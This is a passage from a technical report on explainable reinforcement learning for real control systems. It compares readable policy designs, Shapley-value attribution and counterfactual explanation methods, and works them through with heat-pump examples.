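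A bridge agency can add its own rule to the tree ahead of the learned one. For example, it might require rehabilitation whenever more than 10 percent of the girders are in condition 4, so that only bridges within that limit reach the learned rule. With this trigger, the cost in the second test fell from 1,591 to 1,561. Costs varied so much between simulated bridges that the gain could be chance, but the trigger did no visible harm. An agency could impose the same trigger on a neural network from outside, as Google does with its safety constraints, but with the tree it can also see which learned decisions the trigger replaces.

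Even a rule this short is easy to misread. It selects maintenance only when roughly 70 percent or more of the girders are in condition 1, the best condition. Moayyedi and Yang suggest that maintenance may be enough where condition 1 is more common than condition 2, but with 60 percent of the girders in condition 1 and 30 percent in condition 2, the sum is about −0.65 and the rule selects repair. The rule also never selects replacement, however bad the bridge's condition. An engineer can see that at once in the tree but would have to search for it in a network. Moayyedi and Yang warn that the policy depends on their assumptions about costs and deterioration, which bridge owners would have to check before using it.

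### Readable control of home heating

The closest study for heat pumps is *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump Control through Asymmetric Differentiable Decision Trees* (Van Puyvelde, Zareh and Develder, 2025). It trains a network to control a simulated heat pump, then fits soft trees to copy the network instead of training them on reward. The controller sets one of five power levels based on the hour, the indoor and outdoor temperatures and the lowest comfortable temperature. Each tree grows one node at a time, always at the leaf that differs most from the network, so decisions that are easy to copy need few questions. In a two-week test, the larger of these lopsided trees came closer to the network's reward than full trees with the same number of nodes.

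Van Puyvelde and colleagues report comfort and cost only as one combined reward, which weights electricity cost a hundred times as heavily as discomfort. Readers therefore can't tell whether a tree saved money by letting the house get cold.

*How to Effectively Manage the Energy in Residential Systems* (2026) gives separate figures for decision trees produced by TreeC. TreeC is a search method that scores whole trees in simulation, and is not reinforcement learning. The trees cost about as much to run as predictive control, which plans ahead with a model of the house. The reinforcement learning agents cost significantly more and left 24 kelvin-hours of discomfort (one kelvin-hour is one degree outside the comfort range for one hour). Occupants may start to notice discomfort at around 7 kelvin-hours. One very simple tree just holds the room at about 21.2 °C, slightly above the required 21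 °C.

TreeC has also run on real equipment. *Real-world validation of safe reinforcement learning, model predictive control* (Ruddick, Ceusters and colleagues, 2024) tested it on four reproductions of a house's electrical circuit, with solar panels, batteries and a stand-in for a car charger. The tree, predictive control and simple hand-written rules came within 0.6 percent of each other on cost, while a reinforcement learning agent that was still training cost 25.5 percent more. This supports using readable controllers but only weakly supports learning them, since the hand-written rules did about as well.

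### Trees that stay hard while they learn

A tree trained with hard splits throughout doesn't need to be hardened afterwards. An early example, *Conservative Q-Improvement* (Roth, Topin and colleagues, 2019), grew trees directly by reinforcement learning. Each tree starts as a single leaf, and a leaf splits only if the estimated gain in return exceeds a threshold. The threshold falls slowly until a split happens and then resets. In a simulated robot-navigation task, the trees averaged 20 nodes and a reward of −18.6, compared with 194 nodes and −75.7 for an older method.

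Each leaf in these trees stores a value for every action. An operator could therefore see roughly how much better one action is than another, which isn't possible with the extracted trees described earlier. The difference would be an average over all the states that reach the leaf.

SYMPOL, a method by Marton and colleagues, trains decision trees with the gradient methods used for neural networks. The tree makes yes-or-no splits whenever the agent acts, and SYMPOL treats them as smooth only when calculating how to adjust them. After pruning, the trees had about 50 nodes on average. They matched a neural network at balancing a pole on a cart, where both scored 500, but did worse on the pendulum task (−323 against −191) and much worse at landing a simulated spacecraft (−57 against 241).

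One of their examples shows what an engineer can gain by reading a policy before using it. In a grid puzzle, an agent had to reach a goal without stepping into lava, and it succeeded consistently. But its decision tree mostly kept an empty square on the agent's left, which meant the agent was following the wall. Nothing in the tree concerned the goal. When the researchers moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck. Opaque policies trained on the same puzzle had the same fault, but their good scores hid it. After training with varied positions, the new tree checked for the goal and solved the altered puzzles.

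### Showing what the agent is trading off

*Reward decomposition* gives operators the expected gain that most trees and programs leave out. The designers divide the reward into named components, and the agent learns a separate action value for each one. For a heat pump with two components, the total is

Q(s,a) = Q_cost(s,a) + Q_comfort(s,a),

and the agent takes the action with the highest total. Suppose a simpler heat pump looks only one hour ahead. It loses one point for every 5 cents it spends and further points for discomfort. At 21 °C, it has learned these values:

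| Price | Action | Cost | Comfort | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cents | heat | −2 | −1 | **−3** |
| 10 cents | wait | 0 | −5 | −5 |
| 30 cents | heat | −6 | −1 | −7 |
| 30 cents | wait | 0 | −5 | **−5** |

At 10 cents, the pump heats because it gains four points for comfort and loses two for money. At 30 cents, it would lose six points for the same comfort, so it waits. This explanation shows both the trade-off and how the agent decides, because the agent chooses by adding up these numbers.

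The table also shows what would change the decision. Four points are worth 20 cents, so the choice changes at that price. Designers can also give each component a weight, and *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) points out that changing a weight does not change what each component predicts. If the weight on comfort were more than one and a half times as large, the pump would heat even at 30 cents. For an agent that looks further ahead, this calculation is only a first estimate, because new weights would also alter its later choices.

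All the components must be estimated for the same future behaviour. If the cost component were estimated as though the agent took the cheapest action in every later hour, it would leave out the heating needed for comfort, and the total would be too optimistic.

Researchers first decomposed rewards into components to speed up learning. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) drew the components as "reward bars" and tested them with users. Outside games, the robot in *A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-Level Robotic Explanations* (2023) chooses a point in a camera image by adding up value maps, one for each component. *Explainable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Extended Reality Codec Adaptation* (2024) applies the method to compressing data for virtual and augmented reality. These are research prototypes. Decomposition seems to reduce an agent's return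 only slightly, at least in the simulated highway driving of *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022), where an agent with a decomposed reward learned about as well as one without.

Named components don't explain a choice when the trade-off lies within one of them. In the original heat pump example, neither action at 21 °C takes the room out of its comfort band, so the whole 8-cent difference falls under cost. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) addresses this by also dividing each component by when the agent expects it. This would show the household that heating at the low price costs 10 cents now and nothing in the next hour, while waiting costs nothing now and 18 cents in the next hour.

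The method suits agents whose reward is a sum of things people recognise. An operator of the bike-sharing agent could compare the expected shortages with the transfers, and might question the ratio between them. The method would add much less to Trane's cooling agent, which minimised predicted energy use and handled everything else through constraints. The values usually still come from neural networks, so an operator can see that waiting scores −5 for comfort but not how the network calculated that number or whether it is right.

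### Decisions that pass through named concepts

A *concept-bottleneck policy* works in two stages. The first turns the state into answers to named questions, such as whether a patient's blood sugar is rising, and the second chooses an action based only on those answers. People usually have to label many examples to train the first stage, and *LICORICE* (2024) presents a method that needs fewer.

The most relevant result outside games comes from *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (Raman, Milani and Fang, 2026), which used a simulator of type 1 diabetes in which the agent chooses an insulin dose every five minutes. The agent has six inputs, including blood sugar, its recent trend, carbohydrate intake and the insulin still active. The concepts are yes-or-no thresholds on these inputs. From a long list, the method picks the concepts that best separate states with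 different action values. With a quarter of the concepts selected, the policy performed 44 percent better than with the best of three simpler selection methods.

How much return the policy loses depends on how many concepts there are and how often the first stage gets them right. In the task of balancing a pole on a cart, a policy with two concepts could reach only 38 out of 100, while three concepts at 95 percent accuracy gave 77. In the insulin task, the researchers found that even 95 percent accuracy would not be enough for near-optimal results, but the first stage made no errors there because it only had to compare measurements with thresholds.

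Raman and colleagues also prove that the loss in return can't exceed

2ε / (1 − γ)²,

where ε is the largest difference in action value between two states with identical concepts. This limit is very loose. If the heat pump's concepts covered the temperature but not the price, ε would be 20 cents and, at γ = 0.9, the limit would be €40. The true loss, discounted over all future hours, would be at most about 25 cents.

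Operators can also intervene by correcting an agent's concepts. If an agent wrongly recorded that a patient had not eaten, a nurse could correct that answer and let the second stage choose the dose again. Raman and colleagues simulated such corrections in games and the cart task, and found that the corrections helped most when the concepts were well chosen. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025), a dissertation, calls studies with people the most pressing need in this area.

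The second stage is often a neural network, so readable concepts don't guarantee a readable policy. An engineer can print all eight cases for three yes-or-no concepts, but ten concepts produce 1,024 cases. Engineers can still test whether the concepts control the action. *Prism* (2026) does this for the game of Go by swapping the concept in 500 positions and counting how often the move changes.

### Hidden information in the concepts

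The first stage of a concept policy often scores concepts as decimals, and training can make those scores carry information other than the concept. A heat pump's first stage might score "the room is cold" at 0.81 when electricity is cheap and 0.84 when it is expensive. The second stage could then respond to the price, while the operator saw a cold room in both cases. Researchers call this *leakage*. According to *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025), the more a model leaks, the harder its reasoning is for the people overseeing it to understand.

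*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is useful. Lists of concepts are usually incomplete, and a model confined to an incomplete list can perform badly. Leakage also need not spoil corrections if training includes cases with all the concepts set to their true values. If an important concept is missing, even a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions.

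The argument concerns classifiers, and its last step is less convincing for agents. If an agent's action depends only on the listed concepts, they explain it completely, even when the action is poor because the list is missing something. Leakage may improve the action, but a person told that the room was cold, when the action depended on the price, has not learned how the agent chose. Fixed thresholds on measured inputs, as in the insulin study, avoid this problem because they leave no decimals that could carry extra information.

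### Decisions by resemblance to an example

A *prototype policy* compares the current situation with a few stored examples and acts according to which it resembles. Xiong, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Optimizing Heterogeneous Energy Storage Systems*, built one for a simulated solar plant that stores energy in a battery and as hydrogen. They wrote four examples by hand. In one, the price is high, there is little sun and the battery is full, so the battery should discharge. In another, the price is low, there is plenty of sun and the battery is empty, so it should charge. The battery's power is its similarity to the charging example minus its similarity to the discharging one, where

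similarity = log((d² + 1) / (d² + 0.00001))

and d is the distance between the current situation and the example in the network's internal representation.

Xiong and colleagues trained this policy to imitate a finished network, so it is a copy in the same sense as VIPER's trees, although the copy then runs the plant. They tested it with real price and solar data in four versions of the task:

| Storage | Reward, original network | Reward, prototype policy |
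|---|---|---|
| Battery and hydrogen | 12.42 | 7.43 |
| Battery and hydrogen, equipment costs ignored | 24.44 | 23.63 |
| Battery only | 14.70 | 15.69 |
| Hydrogen only | 7.66 | 7.48 |

The readable policy earned 40 percent less than the network in the first version, which is the most realistic, and did about as well in the others. Hand-written examples were important. A variant that instead took its examples from clusters in the data scored −98 in the first version. *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) nevertheless proposes choosing examples automatically from the agent's own records, and reports that the agent still performs well.

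An explanation such as "The battery discharged because this hour resembled the discharging example" is easy to understand. But the network measures resemblance in its internal representation, and two situations that are close there may look quite different to an operator. The operator learns which example mattered but not which features of the hour made it similar.

### How far each design meets the six requirements

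The table assumes that each design controls the system itself.

| Requirement | Hard tree | Reward decomposition | Concept policy | Prototype policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons for one decision | Yes, as conditions | Yes, as expected gains and losses | Yes, if nothing leaks | Partly, as a resemblance |
| What change would alter it | Yes, by calculation | Yes for weights; inputs need testing | Yes, in terms of concepts | Only by testing |
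| General behaviour known before use | Yes, if small | No | Yes, with few concepts | Roughly |
| Known limits | Partly, through checks | No | Partly, since missing concepts are visible | No |
| A checkable record | Yes | Yes, with the network's version | Yes, with the network's version | Yes, with the examples and the network's version |
| Understanding enough to override | Partly | Largely, if the values are accurate | Partly, by correcting a concept | Weakly |

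Engineers could combine hard trees with reward decomposition. Moayyedi and Yang, like Marton and colleagues, train their trees alongside a network that estimates future returns, and the finished policy doesn't need that network. If the network instead estimated the cost of the work and the risk of failure separately for each action, a bridge engineer could read the tree's rule and also see what a repair this year is expected to save.

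## Attributing an action to the inputs that drove it

Uber's matching software and Royal Bank of Canada's trading agent already run on deep networks. An engineer who has to explain such a network without changing it can use attribution, which gives each input a share of the credit for an output. The engineer hides or alters inputs and records how the output changes. These tests run on the network that makes the decisions, so a surrogate model can't introduce errors. Saulières counts 90 works that explain single actions, and 47 of them use some form of attribution.

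### Heatmaps for agents that work from images

When the input is an image, the usual result is a *saliency map*, a heatmap laid over the image. Perturbation methods blur a small patch and measure how much the agent's output changes. Gradient methods use the network's weights to calculate how sensitive the output is to each region. Attention methods build a component into the network that gives some regions more weight than others, then display those weights.

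Most saliency research uses video games, though *The Real Deal* (2022), a review of learned traffic signals, mentions heatmaps for a controller that works from images. Cheng, Yu and Xing (2025), in *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, note that saliency methods often explain low-level features rather than high-level decisions. A bright patch over a queue of cars shows that the network is sensitive to that area, but not whether the queue made a green light more or less likely.

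### Sharing the credit among inputs

For inputs such as temperature and price, the standard tool is the *Shapley value*, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide a payoff among the members of a team. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) illustrates it with a parliament of 100 members. Two parties have 49 seats each and another has 2. Any two parties can pass a law together and none can do it alone, so each gets a third of the credit.

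To explain an agent, researchers treat the inputs as the team and the output, such as the probability of heating, as the payoff. The share of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(C and i) − v(C) ]

Here n is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every group C of inputs that leaves out i. The size of the group is |C|, and v(C) is the output when only the inputs in C are known. The result is the average change in the output when input i is revealed, taken over every possible order of revealing the inputs one at a time.

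Take the heat pump at 21 °C and 10 cents, and suppose that all six cases in its table are equally likely:

| Known inputs | Cases that remain | Probability of heating |
|---|---|---|
| None | all six | 1/2 |
| Temperature | two | 1/2 |
| Price | three | 2/3 |
| Both | one | 1 |

If the temperature comes first, it adds nothing and the price then adds 1/2. If the price comes first, it adds 1/6 and the temperature then adds 1/3. Averaging over the two orders gives the temperature a share of 1/6 and the price a share of 1/3. The shares sum to 1/2, the amount by which the output exceeds its average.

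Shapley proved that only this division meets four fairness conditions. The shares add up to the total. Inputs that always make the same difference get equal shares, and an input that never makes a difference gets nothing. If an agent follows one policy some of the time and another the rest of the time, each input's share is the average of its shares under the two policies, weighted by how often the agent follows each.

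That proof is the main argument for Shapley values over other attributions, but it applies only once v(C) is defined. Defining it requires deciding what to substitute for missing inputs, because a network trained on temperature and price can't run with one of them blank.

### One decision, two sets of shares

Suppose now that only three cases occur, equally often: 19 °C at 30 cents, 21 °C at 10 cents, and 23 °C at 10 cents. The pump heats in the first two, so its average output is 2/3. The policy has not changed, and we are still explaining the decision at 21 °C and 10 cents.

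One way to fill in a hidden input is to use only values that occur with the known inputs. If the price is 10 cents, the room must be at 21 or 23 °C. Another way is to draw the hidden input independently of the known ones, which can pair a price of 10 cents with 19 °C even though the two never occur together.

| Known inputs | Filled in from real cases | Filled in independently |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2/3 | 2/3 |
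| Temperature | 1 | 2/3 |
| Price | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| **Temperature's share** | **5/12** | **1/6** |
| **Price's share** | **−1/12** | **1/6** |

Both sets of shares sum to 1/3, as they should, but they support different explanations. In one, the temperature drove the decision and the low price counted slightly against it, while in the other the two inputs mattered equally.

The negative share is calculated correctly, because the pump heats in half of the low-price cases but in two-thirds of all three cases, which makes a low price weak evidence that the pump is off. But the share has the wrong sign as an explanation of the action, since at 21 °C the pump heats only because power is cheap. Filling in inputs from real cases measures how knowing an input changes an observer's prediction of the action, which can differ from how the input affects the policy's choice.

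Beechey and colleagues still prefer real cases because independent filling can produce impossible states, for which a network's output means little. The argument for independent filling is that it always gives a share of zero to an input the policy never uses. With real cases, such an input can get credit because it tends to accompany one the policy does use. For example, a recorded outdoor temperature could get a share even if the heat pump's policy did not use it. Beechey and colleagues reply that neural networks tend to use every input a little, so few inputs are truly irrelevant.

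The choice between filling in missing data from real cases and filling it in independently could have legal consequences. The Court of Justice of the EU wants people to understand which of their data a company used. Filling in from real cases could give an item that the agent never used a share of the credit for its action, while filling in independently could base the shares on combinations of data that no person has. A recipient who sees only a bar chart cannot tell which method produced it. SHAP, the software package that most researchers use for this, fills in missing data independently. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2023) reports that earlier work on agents implicitly assumed independence.

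### The action, the prediction and the result

A second choice is which quantity to divide among the inputs. Beechey and colleagues distinguish the action the agent chose, the return someone predicts the agent will obtain, and the return it actually obtains. For the return obtained, v(C) is the agent's expected return if it had only the inputs in C whenever it was in this state, and all its inputs in every other state.

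With the price and heating assumptions from the start of the report, and all six cases equally likely when filling in, the heat pump's shares at 21 °C and 10 cents are:

| Quantity shared out | Total | Temperature | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of heating, above average | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| Predicted return, above average | 5.75 cents | 1.42 cents | 4.33 cents |
| Return obtained, above that without either reading | 12.53 cents | 4.18 cents | 8.35 cents |

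The second row compares the future electricity bills that an observer would predict with and without each reading, while the agent still sees both. In the third row, the agent acts without the hidden readings. With neither reading, the pump would heat only half the time in this state. Each wrong choice costs 8 cents, and the state recurs.

An input can contribute to one of these quantities and not to another. In an example from Beechey and colleagues, a vehicle turns left at a junction because of a road sign, but both roads are equally short, so the sign gets a large share of the action and none of the return. In another example, an agent on a small grid always moves north. Its vertical position gets a share of −0.5 in the predicted return from one of the squares, although knowing the position changes neither the agent's move nor its result.

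Several earlier studies had applied SHAP to a network that predicts returns. Beechey and colleagues point out that the resulting attributions explain the prediction but not the agent's behaviour or performance. Uber's driver-value network also predicts returns, so attribution could show why it gives a driver's position a high value, but not why the matching software sent that driver to a particular rider.

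Even attributing the action itself can mislead if the method averages the numbers used to label actions. If a traffic agent outputs the number of the signal phase it chose, averaging phases 1 and 3 gives phase 2, which may serve a different road. Dividing the probability of each phase among the inputs avoids this problem. This approach also suits agents that sample their actions from probabilities, such as Royal Bank of Canada's, though it explains only the probability of buying, not the outcome of the random draw.

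### Attribution in traffic, power and industry

Saulières's survey lists studies that use SHAP to explain traffic-light control and emergency control in a power system, and one that uses LIME to explain heating and ventilation control. LIME makes small random changes to one state and fits a weighted sum to the agent's responses. A trial discussed later with other user studies tested lists of important inputs on intensive-care doctors.

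*The Real Deal* describes a controller for a simulated roundabout that reads vehicle detectors in the road. Detectors further from the roundabout got higher SHAP values, which the review explains by saying they are better signs of congestion. That is plausible, but the SHAP values alone don't establish it. Detectors on the same road also tend to register the same queue. If SHAP hides one detector's reading and fills it in independently of the others, the network may receive a long queue with a gap in the middle, which real traffic would seldom produce.

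*Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* (2025) applies SHAP to an agent that controls industrial compressed air. It averages the SHAP values over many states to find the inputs that matter most, plots each input's SHAP value against its reading, and breaks down single decisions. The plots can show developers whether the agent has learned something physically sensible. If the SHAP value for pressure rose where it should physically fall, an engineer would know to check how the agent responds to pressure.

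Beechey and colleagues prove that if the values for hidden inputs are drawn from real cases, each input's shares in an action average zero over the states the agent visits. Because positive shares in some states cancel negative ones in others, engineers usually average the absolute values instead. For the heat pump with six equally likely cases, this gives 0.39 for temperature and 0.17 for price. These averages rank temperature far ahead, but at 21 °C, the only temperature at which the pump has a real choice, price has twice temperature's share.

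SHAP also explains one moment at a time. In *SPOTting the Future* (2026), an agent recommends signal phases at a simulated junction and a human operator decides whether to follow them. The paper's method looks several steps ahead and reveals warning signs that SHAP misses. The researchers designed the test, a traffic disruption, to expose this weakness, so it confirms that the weakness exists but doesn't show how often it would matter to an operator.

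### What the calculation costs

Exact Shapley values require v(C) for every group of inputs, and each extra input doubles the number of groups. The heat pump has four. Trane's cooling agent read 50 measurements, which form about a quadrillion groups, and computing v(C) for each would require averaging over many states.

*Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Beechey and Şimşek, 2025) does most of the computation in advance by training two extra networks. The first learns to predict the agent's action probabilities from states in which some inputs have been replaced by an impossible value. Many different states look identical once inputs are missing, so the best available prediction is the average of the action probabilities across those states, which is the v(C) in the formula. The second network learns shares that add up to the first network's outputs, and a final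 step spreads any remainder equally over the inputs. After training, the second network produces all the shares for a state in a single pass.

They tested this on games and grid puzzles. In a small version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, with 8 inputs and 53 states, they could compare the results with exact values, and the mean squared error fell below 0.01. A mean squared error of 0.01 means that a probability is typically off by about 0.1. The heat pump's price had a share of −1/12, or about −0.08, so an error of that size could reverse its sign.

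The method also ran on a version with 36 inputs and at least 280 billion states, where training took about as many steps as with 24 inputs. Nobody can calculate the exact shares at that size, and the second network's low training error shows only that it had learned to explain the first network's approximations. Beechey and Şimşek found a promising shortcut that removes the first network and replaces each average with a single randomly chosen real state. In the small game, this halved the training time and was as accurate as training with exact averages.

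If an agent keeps learning, the networks that explain it must be updated too. The researchers trained these networks alongside an agent. With one or two updates for each of the agent's, the errors jumped whenever the agent improved quickly. Ten or more updates kept the errors fairly low. A company could do this for a matching agent that changes daily, but it would have two more networks to monitor. Beechey and Şimşek say that user studies and practical deployment are still essential.

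### Testing an explanation by changing the situation

An attribution can correctly describe a network's sensitivities and still lead people to a false explanation of the agent's behavior. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) demonstrated this for saliency maps in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*. They searched 90 papers and found that 11 of them made a total of 46 claims about agents based on saliency maps. Only 3 of those claims had further experimental evidence.

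Atrey and colleagues then tested some typical claims about saliency maps on two video games. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball to knock bricks out of a wall, and a gap through the wall lets the ball score heavily from behind. Saliency maps are bright around the gap, and a common interpretation is that the agent has learned to aim for it. If so, the bright area should follow the gap when it moves. When Atrey and colleagues shifted and mirrored the wall, this pattern did not hold, and the brightness depended heavily on the gap's position on the screen.

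In saliency maps for Amidar, a maze game with enemies, the score display was often as bright as the player. Freezing the score, making it count down, resetting it at intervals, or replacing it with random numbers worsened the agent's results by different amounts, but the maps stayed much the same. Enemies seemed brighter to observers when they were near the player, but measurements over 1,000 frames showed no consistent relationship between brightness and distance, and moving the enemies made almost no difference.

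Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps can suggest hypotheses but can't confirm them. Their evidence is old and comes from games, but the same test can be applied to any agent with a simulator. An engineer who thinks the roundabout agent responds to congestion can move the queue to another approach and check whether the agent's choices and the attribution change to match. The unit tests that Luo and colleagues wrote for Trane's cooling models were the same type of intervention.

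Later work has mostly made tests of attributions more systematic. A common test hides the inputs with the largest shares and measures how far the output falls. Another keeps only those inputs and checks that the output stays about the same. Saulières describes a benchmark that scores methods on fidelity, stability and computing time. But only 55 of the 238 papers that the survey places squarely in the field compare their explanations with another method's. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that saliency maps for agents have remained mainly exploratory, and finds only two earlier studies that analysed them systematically.

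These tests don't settle the disagreement over the heat pump. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) warns that researchers measure faithfulness in several ways that are not equivalent, and that any method built to make its shares add up will pass a test of whether they do. Both attributions for the heat pump pass that test. Each also passes the hiding test if the test fills in the hidden input the same way the attribution did. When the input is filled in from real cases, hiding the temperature lowers the output from 1 to 1/2 and hiding the price changes nothing, which fits shares of 5/12 and −1/12. When it is filled in independently, hiding either input lowers the output by 1/3, which fits equal shares.

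The tests therefore check an attribution against the network under a given assumption, but not a person's interpretation of it, such as that the agent aims for gaps or watches for congestion. Checking the interpretation still takes an experiment on the situation itself, and the objection of Atrey and colleagues stands wherever nobody has done one.

### Explaining a habit instead of a single act

Some complaints about agents concern a pattern of actions rather than a single one. *BXRL* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical music service that plays "The Final Countdown" for 10 percent of requests. The song is a reasonable choice each time, so explaining one choice would reveal nothing wrong. A driver who keeps getting poor trips and an operator whose heat pumps all switch on at once have similar complaints.

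Rachum and colleagues propose making the habit itself the thing to explain. They define a behaviour as any function m(π) that turns a policy π into a number, with a higher number meaning that the policy shows more of the behaviour. For tailgating, they take a fixed set of situations in which the car ahead is close and average the probability that the agent does *not* slow down. For the heat pump, a measure of responsiveness to price could be

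m(π) = probability of heating at 21 °C and 10 cents − probability of heating at 21 °C and 30 cents,

which is 1 for the policy in the table and 0 for a pump that ignores the price.

The measure depends only on the policy's choices in the listed situations, so engineers can calculate it without running a simulation. They could then use Shapley values to divide it among the inputs, find the training experiences that raised it, or look for the smallest change to the policy that would lower it. Rachum and colleagues work out how to adapt an existing method for each of these tasks but do not implement any of them.

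In their demonstration, an agent in a driving simulator first learned to avoid crashes by slowing down and keeping to the right, then began to drive faster and crash more. The researchers chose six situations in which the agent was about to cause a crash and tracked the probability of the dangerous action through training. They could already explain the rise in crashes from the reward, because the agent gained more from the extra speed than it lost in collisions. Dividing credit among the car's inputs would not have revealed that reason.

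The definition is still an advance, because it requires people to say what they want explained before they look for an explanation. It would also let a supervisor track one number across versions of an agent. Choosing the situations is the difficult part. If a measure of overtaking uses cases with the other car 20 metres ahead, it will miss an agent that pulls out at 10 metres. A company that chose its own situations could also leave out the ones that matter, deliberately or not.

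### Why the shares give neither the rule nor the aim

A faulty heat pump with its temperature rule reversed would always heat at 23 °C, never heat at 19 °C, and heat at 21 °C only when the price is low. If all six combinations of temperature and price are equally likely, its shares at 21 °C and 10 cents are 1/6 for temperature and 1/3 for price, the same as for the working pump. An operator who saw only the shares could not tell whether the pump was faulty.

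The shares also omit the action's purpose. The pump heats now to avoid an 18-cent cost in the next hour, but the next hour's price is not an input, so it can't receive a share. Attributing the return gives the shares in cents but doesn't show what the money would otherwise have been spent on. Beechey and colleagues caution that Shapley values do not reveal causal mechanisms or an agent's internal reasoning.

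Attribution therefore gives only part of the reasons for a decision. An affected person can learn from it which data probably mattered, and a negative share can show that something counted against them. But in the dispute behind *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, CK, who had been denied a phone contract, could not understand her credit score just from knowing that certain data carried equal weight. A list of Shapley values could also be too little to explain a decision to the person affected.

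Attribution is worse at showing what change would alter a decision. At 23 °C and 10 cents, the price gets a share of 1/12 in the probability of heating, but the pump stays off at either price, so the share doesn't mean that waiting for a different tariff would help. To find a change that works, engineers have to alter the inputs and run the policy again.

Averaged shares give a rough idea of how an agent generally behaves before it is used. They mainly help developers, who can spot an agent that relies on an input it should ignore. They don't reveal the agent's limits, because an average over ordinary states doesn't show how the agent responds to a frozen pipe or a failed sensor. Some researchers fit a surrogate tree alongside the Shapley values, which provides a rule but again raises the question of whether the network follows it.

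An investigator can check an attribution only if the company stores more than the chart. The investigator would need the inputs, the network's version, the quantity divided among the inputs, the cases used to fill in hidden inputs, and the method used to sample those cases. Without the last two, the investigator could rerun the heat pump's network correctly and get 1/6 for price where the company had reported −1/12.

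Attribution is least useful to operators deciding whether to override an action. If the action looks odd, a high share for price might prompt an operator to check that the price feed is working. But if the feed is fine, the operator still doesn't know whether heating a warm room will save money.

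## Explaining by comparison and example

Unlike an attribution, a counterfactual explanation gives a change in the inputs that would definitely alter the agent's action. For example, an agent runs a heat pump at 21 °C when the electricity price is 10 cents, but would have kept it off at 30 cents.

The pump would also have stayed off at 23 °C and 10 cents, which gives a second, equally true comparison. The choice between the two depends partly on how many cents count as much as one degree, as it did for decision trees. For an agent that acts over time, it also depends on whether the alternative state could have occurred.

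### Alternatives that could not have happened

Under the assumptions from the start of the report, the room warms or cools by two degrees every hour. If it is at 21 °C now, running the pump differently earlier could not have brought it to 23 °C in this hour, only an hour sooner or later. An explanation that begins "If the room had been at 23 °C" is therefore true of the policy, but it describes a temperature that different control could not have produced in this hour. The room will, however, be at 23 °C an hour from now because the pump is running.

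*Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a review, traces this difficulty to the fact that an agent's state results from earlier events, and the reasons for its action can lie in the past or the future. People who ask what would change a decision may therefore want to know what could have been different before it or what they can change now. A rejected borrower might want to know that a higher income would have secured the loan, which helps them contest the decision, or that raising their income now will secure the next one, which helps them plan.

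### A generator trained on recorded states

Gajcin and colleagues built their bike-sharing agent to demonstrate EARL, a software library that produces counterfactuals for agents. It contains two families of methods.

One comes from Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023), in *GANterfactual-RL*, who developed it for video games. They give the example of a warehouse robot that takes a detour and would have gone straight if no worker had stood in the way. To produce such alternatives automatically, their method works as follows:

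1. Run the agent, record the states it meets, and sort them by the action it chose.
2. Train a network, the generator, to turn a recorded state into a similar one that belongs with a different action.
3. Train a second network to tell generated states from real ones and to predict which action the agent would take.
4. Penalise the generator when the second network spots a fake or predicts the wrong action, and when converting a state to another action and back does not recover the original.

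The penalty for failing to recover the original discourages needless changes. The quality of the records also matters, so the agent acts at random a fifth of the time during recording to reach more varied states. The researchers then drop the random actions, remove duplicates and balance the number of examples per action.

The generator learns from predictions about the agent rather than from the agent itself, so the states it generates don't always change the agent's action. In tests on five game-playing agents, between 46 and 70 percent of the counterfactuals produced the intended action. The rest were false explanations, but an engineer can catch them by running the policy on each generated state.

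### Searching through the agent's environment

Gajcin and Dusparic (2023), in *RACCER*, take the other approach. Their program starts from the current state and tries sequences of actions in a simulator until it finds a state where the agent acts differently. It looks for the sequence with the lowest

L = αR + βF + γS,

where α, β and γ set the importance of each term. R is the number of actions in the sequence, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. F is 1 minus the probability that the agent would choose those actions itself. S is 1 minus the probability that the agent takes the desired action at the end, which the program estimates by simulating the sequence many times.

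The second term keeps the explanation close to what the agent does. Suppose an agent can open a door with a red or a blue key and strongly prefers the blue one. It may be true that the agent would have gone to the door if it had been holding the red key, but that explanation poorly represents the agent's usual behavior, because it hardly ever picks up the red key.

For the heat pump, the search would look for a state in which the pump stays off. One hour of heating, which the agent would choose anyway, brings the room to 23 °C, where the pump stays off at either price, so this state scores well on all three terms. The alternative is to return to 21 °C with the price at 30 cents, but that takes two hours, and the price is then 30 cents only half the time. RACCER would therefore report that the pump will stop when the room reaches 23 °C. This is correct, but it omits that the pump is running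 now because electricity is cheap. A household worried about its bill would learn more from the rejected alternative.

The formula for F also has a technical weakness, because it estimates the agent's probabilities from action values in a way that depends on the unit of reward. The pump always heats in this state, where heating has an 8-cent advantage, but the formula gives heating a probability of 99.97 percent if the engineers count in cents and 52 percent if they count in euros.

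EARL includes the original search and two faster variants. RACCER-Advance looks for future actions that would lead to a different decision. RACCER-Rewind goes back several steps and looks for changes to past actions that would have led to a different decision. Both evolve sequences of actions, much as Hein and colleagues evolved equations.

### The bike-sharing test

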